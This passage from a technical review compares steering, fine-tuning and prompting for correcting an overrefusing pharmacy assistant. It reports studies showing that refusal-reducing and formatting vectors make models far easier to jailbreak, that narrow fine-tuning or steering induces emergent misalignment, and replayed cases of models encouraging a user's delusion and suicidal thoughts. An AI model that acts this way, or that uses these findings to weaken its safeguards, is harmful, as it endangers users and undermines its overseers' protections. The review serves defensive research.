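Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from the other's removes the changes they share. Suppose two of the original weights are (1, 1). Training on sycophantic answers moves them to (1.3, 1.2), and training on candid answers moves them to (0.8, 1.2). The second weight rises both times because both sets of answers are short. The difference between the fine-tuned weights is (0.5, 0), which keeps the change related to sycophancy and drops the change related to length.

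The aim was to learn a behavior from a narrow set of examples and have it appear elsewhere. Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on several such shifts:

- On tests of sycophancy that were further from the training examples than those in earlier work, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model answered and not only its tone.
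- In a small arithmetic task, users suggested an answer to each problem. The suggestion was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering was again better at undoing this.
- When steering toward "evil" behavior, activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics. If the model reasoned in writing first, activation steering also produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer.
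- In the last task, the model had been trained never to refuse school mathematics problems. The researchers had only blatantly harmful requests from which to teach it to refuse, and tested it on harmful requests phrased like mathematics problems. Weight steering worked, while activation steering built from the same refusals did not.

The last task is roughly the reverse of the pharmacy's situation, because the assistant has to recognize a request by its content when the style suggests something else. Unlike a fixed vector, a change to the weights can respond to the input. This may be why it generalized further, but the experiments don't establish the reason.

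Fierro and Roger conclude that weight steering often generalizes further than activation steering before the model's general capabilities degrade. Accounting for that degradation makes the comparison fair, since either method can look strong if evaluators ignore the damage. But they mainly tested one kind of activation steering, difference in means. They also tried an all-layer version, but not the trained methods that came closest to fine-tuning on ordinary benchmarks. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. On the other hand, they didn't tune weight steering much, so its results could probably improve.

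### Fine-tuning and prompting under the same scrutiny

The arithmetic task also shows how ordinary fine-tuning fails. When the user was always right, agreeing with the user and solving the problem gave the same answer, so training could not favor one over the other. The pharmacy runs the same risk if the casual messages in its training data are all harmless.

Adding the right examples can prevent this. In the mathematics task, Fierro and Roger also tried plain fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics problems and refusals of blatantly harmful requests. The refusals generalized surprisingly well to harmful requests disguised as mathematics. An operator who already plans to fine-tune may therefore only need to include some refusals, without using weight arithmetic.

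Long conversations test fine-tuning too, because a chat model's usual manner comes from training. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to this manner during real programming sessions lasting up to thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. Another model scored each reply from 0, for a plain statement of personal preference, to 3, for the cautious reply typical of an assistant.

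Each score was compared with one obtained after meaningless filler text of the same length. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the drop. The drop appeared early and didn't keep growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th.

The size of the effect is less certain. All 23 models continued a session that Claude had produced, so most of them were responding to another model's style. In a larger test with 57 sessions, five judging models disagreed even about whether the average shift was positive. Newer models also varied widely in a September 2026 extension, where Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

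How much prompt instructions weakened in the same sessions depended on how exact they were. When Ding and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a single command with no introduction, its replies late in the session were 13.8 times as long as after filler. When they asked for one exact word or an exact piece of code, the session made no difference. For the pharmacy, "answer briefly" would probably lose its effect sooner than "reply with one sentence from this list".

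Small changes in phrasing also matter. When Ding and colleagues removed a short introduction from the question about programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 0.30 to 1.20, a larger change than many of the differences between models. An operator who tests one version of a system prompt therefore learns only a little about the next.

Few studies test steering, fine-tuning and prompting under the same shift. Tan and colleagues, Nadaf, and Bodin and colleagues tested only steering. Fierro and Roger's main comparison did not include prompting as a competing method. Ranking the three methods by overall robustness therefore requires combining experiments that used different models, behaviors and shifts.

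### Steering as a remedy for drift

The most specific proposal for steering under changing conditions addresses drift over a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the model's default manner. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model's behavior is to its default.

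They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default during programming and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether the model was conscious. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only weakly predicted how far it would move from the previous reply. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that the shift sets in early. The topic of a conversation seems to matter more than its length.

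To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum on the axis, a technique they call activation capping. Let a be the axis shrunk to length 1 and τ the minimum. Then

h′ = h − min(h · a − τ, 0) a

If a = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (3, 1) is already above the minimum and stays as it is. An activation of (0.5, 3) is 1.5 too low, so capping moves it to (2, 3).

Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The minimum value enforced by capping was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping must also adjust many replies that have not drifted.

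The strongest numerical evidence is on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, where capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The evidence on drift is a handful of conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a conscious machine, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. The capped model expressed doubt and suggested healthier steps. In another, Llama had encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are large improvements, but the replays kept the user's messages fixed, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

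Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the same axis. They took Qwen 3 32B after a long programming session and added a multiple of the axis at layer 32. The activations moved back toward their normal position, but the scores for the model's replies fell slightly, by 0.24 points. This doesn't refute capping, because capping acted on several later layers and only when needed, and because Ding and colleagues were measuring whether the model stated preferences, a much milder fault than encouraging a delusion. But an operator can't rely on the axis alone to monitor the model, because the activations can return to normal while the behavior doesn't.

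Prompting is a simpler remedy, but instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as it goes on. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier work that traces this to models paying less attention to the system prompt, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that reinserting the full persona description reduced drift in long simulated conversations. Choosing adaptively when to reinsert it didn't improve stability overall or reduce the number of insertions. Instructions aimed at the specific behavior worked better but required a second model to monitor the conversation. The paper also cautions that a stable persona can still be inaccurate.

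Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens once, after the long session, and nearly every model returned almost to the top score. But the test was easy, because the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences and the questions included one about its favorite programming language. The reminder raised compliance with format instructions it didn't mention by 8.1 percentage points, no more than an unrelated exchange with the same structure did. Interrupting the conversation may therefore matter more than the reminder's content.

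Neither the work on capping nor the work on reminders compared the two on the same conversations. The pharmacy could start by repeating its instructions every few messages, which requires no access to the model's activations. Capping along the Assistant Axis would not fix the pharmacy's original problem, because a model can refuse a harmless question while behaving entirely like an assistant.

### Whether larger models resist steering

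A steering vector might also stop working when the operator moves to a more capable model. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the usable range of steering strengths shrinks as models grow. The model recovers if the steering is too weak and produces incoherent text if it is too strong. The post predicts that at some model size, no usable strength will remain.

One post tested steering by trying to make Google's Gemma 3 models give a wrong answer when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and the steering vector pushed toward "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple programming problems, but the largest models became incoherent before they produced "owl". Two further questions, on geography and planets, showed the same trend among the three smaller models. The post also cites signs that Llama 3.3 70B can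 recover from steering, and evidence that models can weakly detect it.

The experiment is small and uses a crude vector, built from one pair of words in one sentence. Commenters on the post suggest using more layers and more varied questions. One reports no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters, although that method acts on the weights. The author agrees that planting a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard case, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. Redundant storage would explain the result even if larger models don't resist steering in general.

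Experiments on dispositions and style suggest the opposite. When Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered summaries, larger models responded better and tolerated stronger steering. In the work on the Assistant Axis, Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the three models and also the most likely to adopt another persona when steered away from its default. Overrefusal is a disposition, so these results are more relevant to the pharmacy than the caracara example is. But they cover only open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

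One commenter argues that steering methods could improve as models do. The author replies that operators would then depend on someone continually finding better methods, which is a weaker position than having a method that lasts. The pharmacy would face a smaller version of this problem at every upgrade. A vector built for one model's activations may not work in another, so the engineers would have to build and test the vector again.

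## Side effects on safety and other abilities

Steering a model to refuse less usually leaves its general knowledge and mathematical ability intact, but it can make the model much easier to jailbreak. Steering vectors with harmless purposes, such as controlling the output format, have also made models easier to jailbreak. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too. Less is known about prompting, although the existing results mostly favor it.

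### Three tests of a steered model

Goyal and Daumé III built steering vectors to reduce overrefusal, the pharmacy's problem, and tested the steered models for all three kinds of specificity. They measured general specificity by fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K, control specificity with plainly worded harmful requests, and robust specificity with jailbreak text placed before such requests. They graded the answers with Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. The safety score is one minus the model's harm score, so 1 is best.

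Goyal and Daumé III compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. Four were difference in means, a linear probe, a supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, is meant to remove needless refusals while preserving justified ones. In the main experiment, every method's training examples included harmful requests, so that the vectors would not simply make the models more compliant. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless questions from compliance with harmful ones. For the jailbreak test, they combined 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests to get 2,500 prompts.

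The table shows what happened when they steered the pharmacy's model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear probe.

| Test | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless questions that look harmful (same source as the training data) | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Answers harmless questions that look harmful (harder set, different source) | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.47 |
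| Safety score, plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Safety score, harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.25 |

An engineer who ran only the first four tests would conclude that the fix worked. The drop of 0.10 on the fifth test, the largest of its kind in the study, is some warning of a problem. Under jailbreaks, the model lost more than half of its already modest protection.

The other methods and models followed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Each range below covers all five methods.

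| Model | Safety, plain requests | Change | Safety, jailbreaks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Goyal and Daumé III observe that often the methods that reduced overrefusal the most also lost the most robustness. But a method can lose robustness without reducing overrefusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the supervised vector made the model answer fewer of the harder harmless questions, by 0.21, and also lowered its safety score under jailbreaks by 0.19.

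Including harmful requests in the training examples had surprisingly little effect. With the difference-in-means method on Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score under jailbreaks fell by 0.28 whether or not the examples included such requests.

The problem also extends beyond refusals. In a second experiment, Goyal and Daumé III steered models to rely on a supplied text over what they learned in training, which is useful when an assistant must answer from a current product leaflet. The steered models did this more often and still answered well without a text. But when the text covered a related topic but didn't contain the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. A pharmacy assistant steered this way might answer a question about one medicine from another medicine's leaflet.

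The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Goyal and Daumé III tested only steering, so their results show that it has side effects, but not whether a LoRA or a new system prompt that reduced overrefusal equally would have smaller ones.

### Why jailbreaks get through

To explain the loss, Goyal and Daumé III plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Harmful requests lay apart from harmless ones, but adding a jailbreak text in front moved them much closer, which makes sense because a jailbreak disguises a request. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones.

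The two-number example shows why changing the strength doesn't help. The refusal direction was v = (2, 1). Suppose the assistant refuses any message whose dot product with v is above 4. Steering with α = −0.5 lowers every score by 2.5:

| Message | Activation | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual dosage question | (1, 3) | 5 | 2.5 | Now answered |
| Plain harmful request | (3, 3) | 9 | 6.5 | Still refused |
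| Same request with a jailbreak | (1, 2.5) | 4.5 | 2 | Now answered |

Steering along v strongly enough to make the model answer the dosage question also makes it answer the jailbroken request, because that request started closer to the refusal threshold. To tell the two apart, the engineers would have to measure something other than the refusal score.

The plots support this account but don't prove it, because they show only two of several thousand dimensions. Two groups that overlap in a plot may be separate in the full space, and a method that uses more than one direction could then tell them apart.

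### Vectors that have nothing to do with safety

The pharmacy might expect this trouble from a vector that reduces refusals, but not from one that controls formatting. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They built the formatting vector from instructions with and without a request to reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.

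Both vectors worked as intended but also weakened safeguards. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1% on Gemma, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on Llama 2 from 61% to 74%. But when Xiong and colleagues sent 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama 3 answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised the share for Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%.

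Automated jailbreaks also became more effective. One of them succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama 2, on 95% with the compliance vector and on almost 89% with the JSON vector. Two weaker attacks also improved, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, so some of the differences are just two or three answers.

For Llama 3, the compliance vector did much more harm than good. The original model refused only 2% of the harmless instructions, which left little room for improvement. Goyal and Daumé III saw much smaller safety losses on plain harmful requests, perhaps because they had penalized compliance with harmful requests when choosing the vector's strength.

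Xiong and colleagues suggest that the first few words of a reply determine whether a model refuses. A safety-trained model usually refuses with a stock opening such as "Sorry, I can't", and if it starts another way, it tends to keep answering. A reply that starts with the opening bracket of a JSON object skips the stock refusal. Consistent with this, steering changed the models' next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests.

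They also found that steering moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one late layer, about 60% of steered harmful requests crossed the line that had separated the two groups. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the percentage means little. If the model detects harm through a dot product w · h, where h is the activation, then adding αv to h changes that score by α(w · v). A JSON steering vector v therefore affects the score unless it is perpendicular to w.

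Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals. Goyal and Daumé III didn't compare against a random vector, so it's unclear how much of the loss they found came from targeting refusals and how much would have come from adding any vector. The pharmacy should run the jailbreak test on every vector, including the one that shortens answers.

### Effects on other behavior

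Refusal is only one of the behaviors that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered toward answering harmful requests, toward fewer hallucinations or toward less bias, and used 17 datasets to see what else changed. They call such unintended changes entanglement and measure them with

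entanglement = √(mean of the squared changes on all other datasets)

If steering changes four other scores by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √50, or about 7.1 points. The measure counts improvements as well as damage, so a high value means the method is imprecise but not necessarily harmful.

The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviors such as sycophancy, favoring particular brands, and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily. Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. Operators who test a steered model only on reasoning or knowledge are therefore checking the abilities least likely to be damaged.

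Some side effects had no obvious connection to the behavior being steered. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests made it much more biased and worse at moral judgments, while the same intervention barely affected those behaviors in Qwen. That intervention tended to increase sycophancy in all three models. The pharmacy wants a milder version of the same change, so its engineers should check whether the assistant has started agreeing with customers who are wrong about a dose.

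Two vectors for the same purpose can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama 3.1 8B to invent fewer facts. One method also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. Testing one's own vector is therefore more reliable than relying on results from someone else's.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, steering was sometimes more effective, but entanglement (unintended changes in other behaviors) often more than doubled. The check needs no examples of the behavior at risk, so it can catch damage that engineers did not think to test for.

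*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social bias in models with only their initial training and in fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the first group, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions, so steering against one behavior also affects others. Whatever the cause, a vector that was precise on the original model may not be precise after fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune first and steer afterwards.

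### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks missing from the training examples, which researchers call forgetting. Each training step changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If the pharmacy trains its assistant only on English questions about painkillers, the assistant's Spanish may get worse, and there will be no Spanish examples to correct it.

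Xiong and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards, including its refusals, and that a few deliberately harmful examples can break them. They also cite a case where training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less safe. The training was meant to favor good answers over bad ones, but it lowered the probability of both, and some of that probability shifted to answers that meant the opposite of the good ones.

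Teaching a model new facts can also make it hallucinate more. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Their explanation is that new facts and invented ones look alike to the model, since neither match anything it has learned. Training on new facts can therefore teach it to make unsupported claims in general. If the pharmacy fine-tunes its assistant on veterinary doses, the assistant may also become more likely to invent doses for products that were not in the training data.

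One side effect is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehavior. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Later studies produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A rank-one LoRA was enough to cause it, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that some fine-tunes add little more than a constant vector.

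The obvious danger for a pharmacy is that its assistant gives bad medical advice. But if someone assembles the training data carelessly and many of the doses are wrong, the assistant could also learn other faults, and testing it only on dosage questions would miss them.

Emergent misalignment differs from a successful jailbreak. In the original experiments, a model could still refuse a direct harmful request while behaving badly in open-ended conversation, so a test of refusals may fail to detect the misalignment.

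### Moving misbehavior from a fine-tune to a vector

If emergent misalignment comes from a change in a few directions, an operator might be able to reproduce it without keeping the fine-tuned weights. Earlier studies disagreed about whether steering could do this. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the same programming requests through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in activations. They added the resulting vectors to the original models' activations while the models processed the prompt and during the first three steps of the answer.

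They then sent 313 harmful requests on unrelated subjects. The table shows the share that received an answer that was both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
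| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering with the vectors reproduced the misbehavior, and in every model the steered version behaved worse than the fine-tuned one. The steered version's harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code. On Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning didn't increase harmful answers to these requests, but steering with the vectors taken from that fine-tuning did.

The comparison isn't quite fair to steering, however. Cao and colleagues used a strength of 3, adding three times the average difference at each of two to four neighboring layers, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream. They also didn't strictly test for emergent misalignment, because they measured harmful answers to harmful requests, which indicate weakened refusals, while the original finding concerned misbehavior that appears without such a request.

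The control experiment is more convincing. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on *secure* code and made a steering vector from that model. Steering with this vector produced no harmful answers on either of two benchmarks, and almost all of the answers were coherent, so the content of the training data clearly mattered. But the fine-tuning itself weakened the safeguards, even though it was ordinary and harmless. The fine-tuned model gave coherent harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests on one benchmark and 15.0% on the other.

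A steered model can score well on safety simply because its answers are incoherent. In a further experiment, the share of harmful answers from Qwen 3.5 27B rose from 0.3% to 37.4% as the steering strength increased from 1 to 2.5. At 5, the highest strength, the share was zero because only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent.

### What is known about prompting

Well-written prompts had few side effects in the comparisons covered earlier, but those comparisons concerned concepts, tone and topics. None of them shows how prompting a model to refuse less affects its jailbreak resistance.

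Prompts can cause emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues cite work in which narrow examples of bad behavior in the prompt made models misbehave more broadly, without a steering vector or any change to the weights. The pharmacy is unlikely to put bad medical advice in its system prompt on purpose, but it might include past conversations as examples without checking them for it.

An attacker could also exploit the instruction to answer ordinary dosage questions, for instance by presenting a harmful request as such a question. The engineers should run the same jailbreak test on a new prompt as on a vector. Goyal and Daumé III's 2,500 prompts would work equally well for either.

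### Making the vector perpendicular to a protected behavior

One response to these side effects is to remove from the vector whatever it shares with a behavior the operator wants to keep. Partial orthogonalization starts with two differences in means. The false-refusal vector f compares harmless questions that look harmful with ordinary ones, and the true-refusal vector t compares harmful requests with ordinary ones. If t has length 1, the method computes

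w = f − λ(t · f)t

and removes w from the activations. With λ = 1, w is perpendicular to t. Suppose f = (2, 1) and t = (0, 1). Their dot product is 1, so w = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0), and removing w leaves the second number, which signals real harm, as it was.

This is one of the few remedies tested under jailbreaks, because Goyal and Daumé III included it among their five methods. On plain harmful requests it did well, changing the safety score by between −0.03 and +0.05. Under jailbreaks, the score fell by 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.09 to 0.12 on the other three models. Goyal and Daumé III describe its trade-offs as more balanced than the other methods', but on Llama 3.1 8B two of those methods lowered the score less.

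This is likely because t comes from plain harmful requests. It protects the direction that distinguishes those requests from ordinary questions, but a jailbroken request no longer stands out in that direction.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler version of the same idea, mixing harmful requests into the examples used to build the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector kept the original's benefits and weakened safeguards less, both with and without jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé III, by contrast, found that adding harmful requests made little difference. But Xiong and colleagues started with a vector that did far more damage, which left more room for improvement.

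### Steering only some inputs

Another way to limit side effects is to leave most messages unsteered. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when a message appears to meet a condition, such as being harmful. CAST compares the message's activation h with a condition vector c using cosine similarity. If c = (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.8, an activation of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 and triggers steering, while (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.32 and does not. An operator can also reverse the condition, for example to refuse everything except questions about medicines. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation saves computation by checking the condition only while the model processes the prompt.

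*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a matrix Δ. It adds λΔh to the activation h, where λ is the steering strength. The matrix is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless messages and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

Suppose the activations of harmless messages all lie along (1, 2), and a typical harmful message has activation (3, 1). Let r = (2, 1) and p = (0.4, −0.2), and let steering change each activation h by Δh = (p · h)r. For (1, 2), p · h = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so steering adds nothing. For (3, 1), p · h = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so steering adds all of r. But if a jailbreak moves the harmful message's activation to (2, 3), p · h is only 0.2, so steering adds only a fifth of r. The method depends on the activations of disguised requests keeping some component that those of harmless messages lack.

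Sheng and colleagues tested it with seven types of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Safe but alarming questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every message | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

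AlphaSteer almost doubled the share of jailbreaks refused and barely increased overrefusal. CAST scored zero on GSM8K because it misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests.

It isn't clear how well AlphaSteer would handle unfamiliar attacks. Goyal and Daumé III cite it as an example of a steering method tuned with jailbreak prompts, and caution that such tuning may not carry over to new jailbreaks.

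*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of steering separately for each token. A small classifier, trained at each layer, estimates how closely a token's activation resembles unwanted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate scales the change made by whatever steering method the operator already uses, so a token with an estimate of 0.9 gets 90% of the usual change.

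DSAS was trained on one toxicity dataset, with 32 examples each of toxic, nontoxic and control text, and tested on another. This is a modest distribution shift, since the source of the prompts changed but the behavior did not. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Panickssery and colleagues' method reduced toxic output from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS reduced it to 9.8% with the same MMLU score. The main experiments included no jailbreaks, and side effects were measured with MMLU and the fluency of ordinary text, two of the less sensitive tests.

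In the same comparison, CAST cut toxicity to 11.1% without any loss on MMLU, so its collapse on mathematics in Sheng and colleagues' tests was probably caused by how they set its condition. AlphaSteer cut toxicity only to 16.3%, which was worse than ordinary steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suspect that its large matrix overfits when there are few examples. Each group found that its own method worked best, and the ranking is likely to change with the task and the amount of data.

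Siu and colleagues, who had no conditional method of their own, added a version of CAST to their five steering methods. When they steered toward answering harmful requests, the condition greatly reduced entanglement without making the steering less effective. The condition worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that test for bias resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold. Even with the condition, steering Llama 3.1 8B against hallucination left it partly jailbroken and far more biased.

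*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding test of these methods, uses messages close to the ones they are supposed to fix. It contains 400 cases in which open models had given harmful answers, each with 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbors. If the original request were for a way to secretly sedate a relative, one harmless neighbor might keep the structure and ask how to secretly plan a party for a relative. Another might keep the alarming word and ask how sedatives work.

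The evaluation scored harmful prompts and their harmless neighbors separately. A method that refused 18 of the 20 harmful prompts, counting the original, and answered 4 of the 10 harmless ones would score 90% and 40%. The evaluation covered AlphaSteer, CAST and two other methods on four models. Methods that blocked the harmful variants well could still refuse many of the harmless neighbors, even when MMLU scores hardly changed. The remedy can therefore cause overrefusal itself, and a customer who asks how sedatives work could be refused.

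All of these conditions are mainly used to add refusals or suppress toxic text, while the pharmacy wants to remove refusals. It could subtract its refusal vector only on messages that look harmless, but a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, so this condition would tend to fail where it matters most. It might do better to reduce refusals for everyone and use a second, separately trained method to restore them for disguised harmful requests. The engineers would have to test the two together, since the effects of two vectors don't reliably add up.

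### Steering during training

Steering can also prevent side effects of fine-tuning. In preventative steering, the operator adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already produces the trait during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

Suppose fitting the training examples requires an activation shift of (2, 1), where the first number represents a tendency to make things up and the second represents the new fact. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the whole shift. If the operator supplies (2, 0) with a steering vector during training, the weights only need to produce (0, 1), and only that shift remains when the vector is removed.

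*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares the method with fine-tuning first and steering against hallucination later. Both approaches brought hallucination back to its original level in the model trained on 1,000 new facts. Steering afterwards reduced accuracy on those facts from 93% to 37% and lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores intact. It barely lowered MMLU scores when the training data caused no unwanted traits, so an operator could apply it as a precaution.

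The researchers call the loss of new facts minor, but a drop in accuracy from 93% to 79% means the model gets about 140 more of the 1,000 facts wrong. That would be too many errors for a list of veterinary doses, although the assistant could look those up in a database instead. The researchers didn't test either approach with adversarial prompts. Preventative steering still requires a full training run, so it could make the pharmacy's fine-tuning safer but wouldn't replace it.

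## What each method costs to build and run

Each method takes resources to make the change, store it, run it on every token and test it. A steering vector takes thousands of times less memory than a prompt and adds almost no computation. This still saves little for an operator with one assistant, because a server can share one copy of a prompt among all customers or merge a LoRA into the weights. Testing a steering vector can also take far more resources than making it.

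### Storage

In a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the weights take 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, and one steering vector takes about 8 KB. A rank-8 LoRA on one square weight matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 8 numbers, which take 131 KB. Operators usually adapt many matrices, and a rank-8 LoRA on every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 42 MB.

A prompt takes more because of attention. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to this one, and the value holds the information they receive from it. The server caches both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Under full multi-head attention, keys and values have 4,096 numbers each, so a 500-token prompt needs

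500 tokens × 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 262 MB

Most newer models need less because they use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which reduces the figure to about 66 MB.

Shared prompt caching saves more memory. If every conversation begins with the same system prompt, the server can keep one copy of the prompt's keys and values for all of them. With 100 customers online, the pharmacy would store 66 MB instead of 6.6 GB. The text has to match from the first token, so the instructions must come before anything that varies, such as a customer's name. Hosted services pass on part of the saving through lower prices. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists cached input for the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the normal price, and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*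 lists it at a fifth for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Sharing doesn't help when every customer needs different instructions. If the pharmacy ran 1,000 versions of its assistant, one for each shop, caching their 500-token prompts would take 66 GB. Storing a rank-8 LoRA for each version would take 42 GB, and storing a steering vector for each would take only 8 MB.

### Wu's overhead formula

Papers on steering often call it cheap without giving a figure. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, objected to this habit and worked out the extra computation for each token:

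overhead = H / (L × (4H² + C(2d_k + d_v)))

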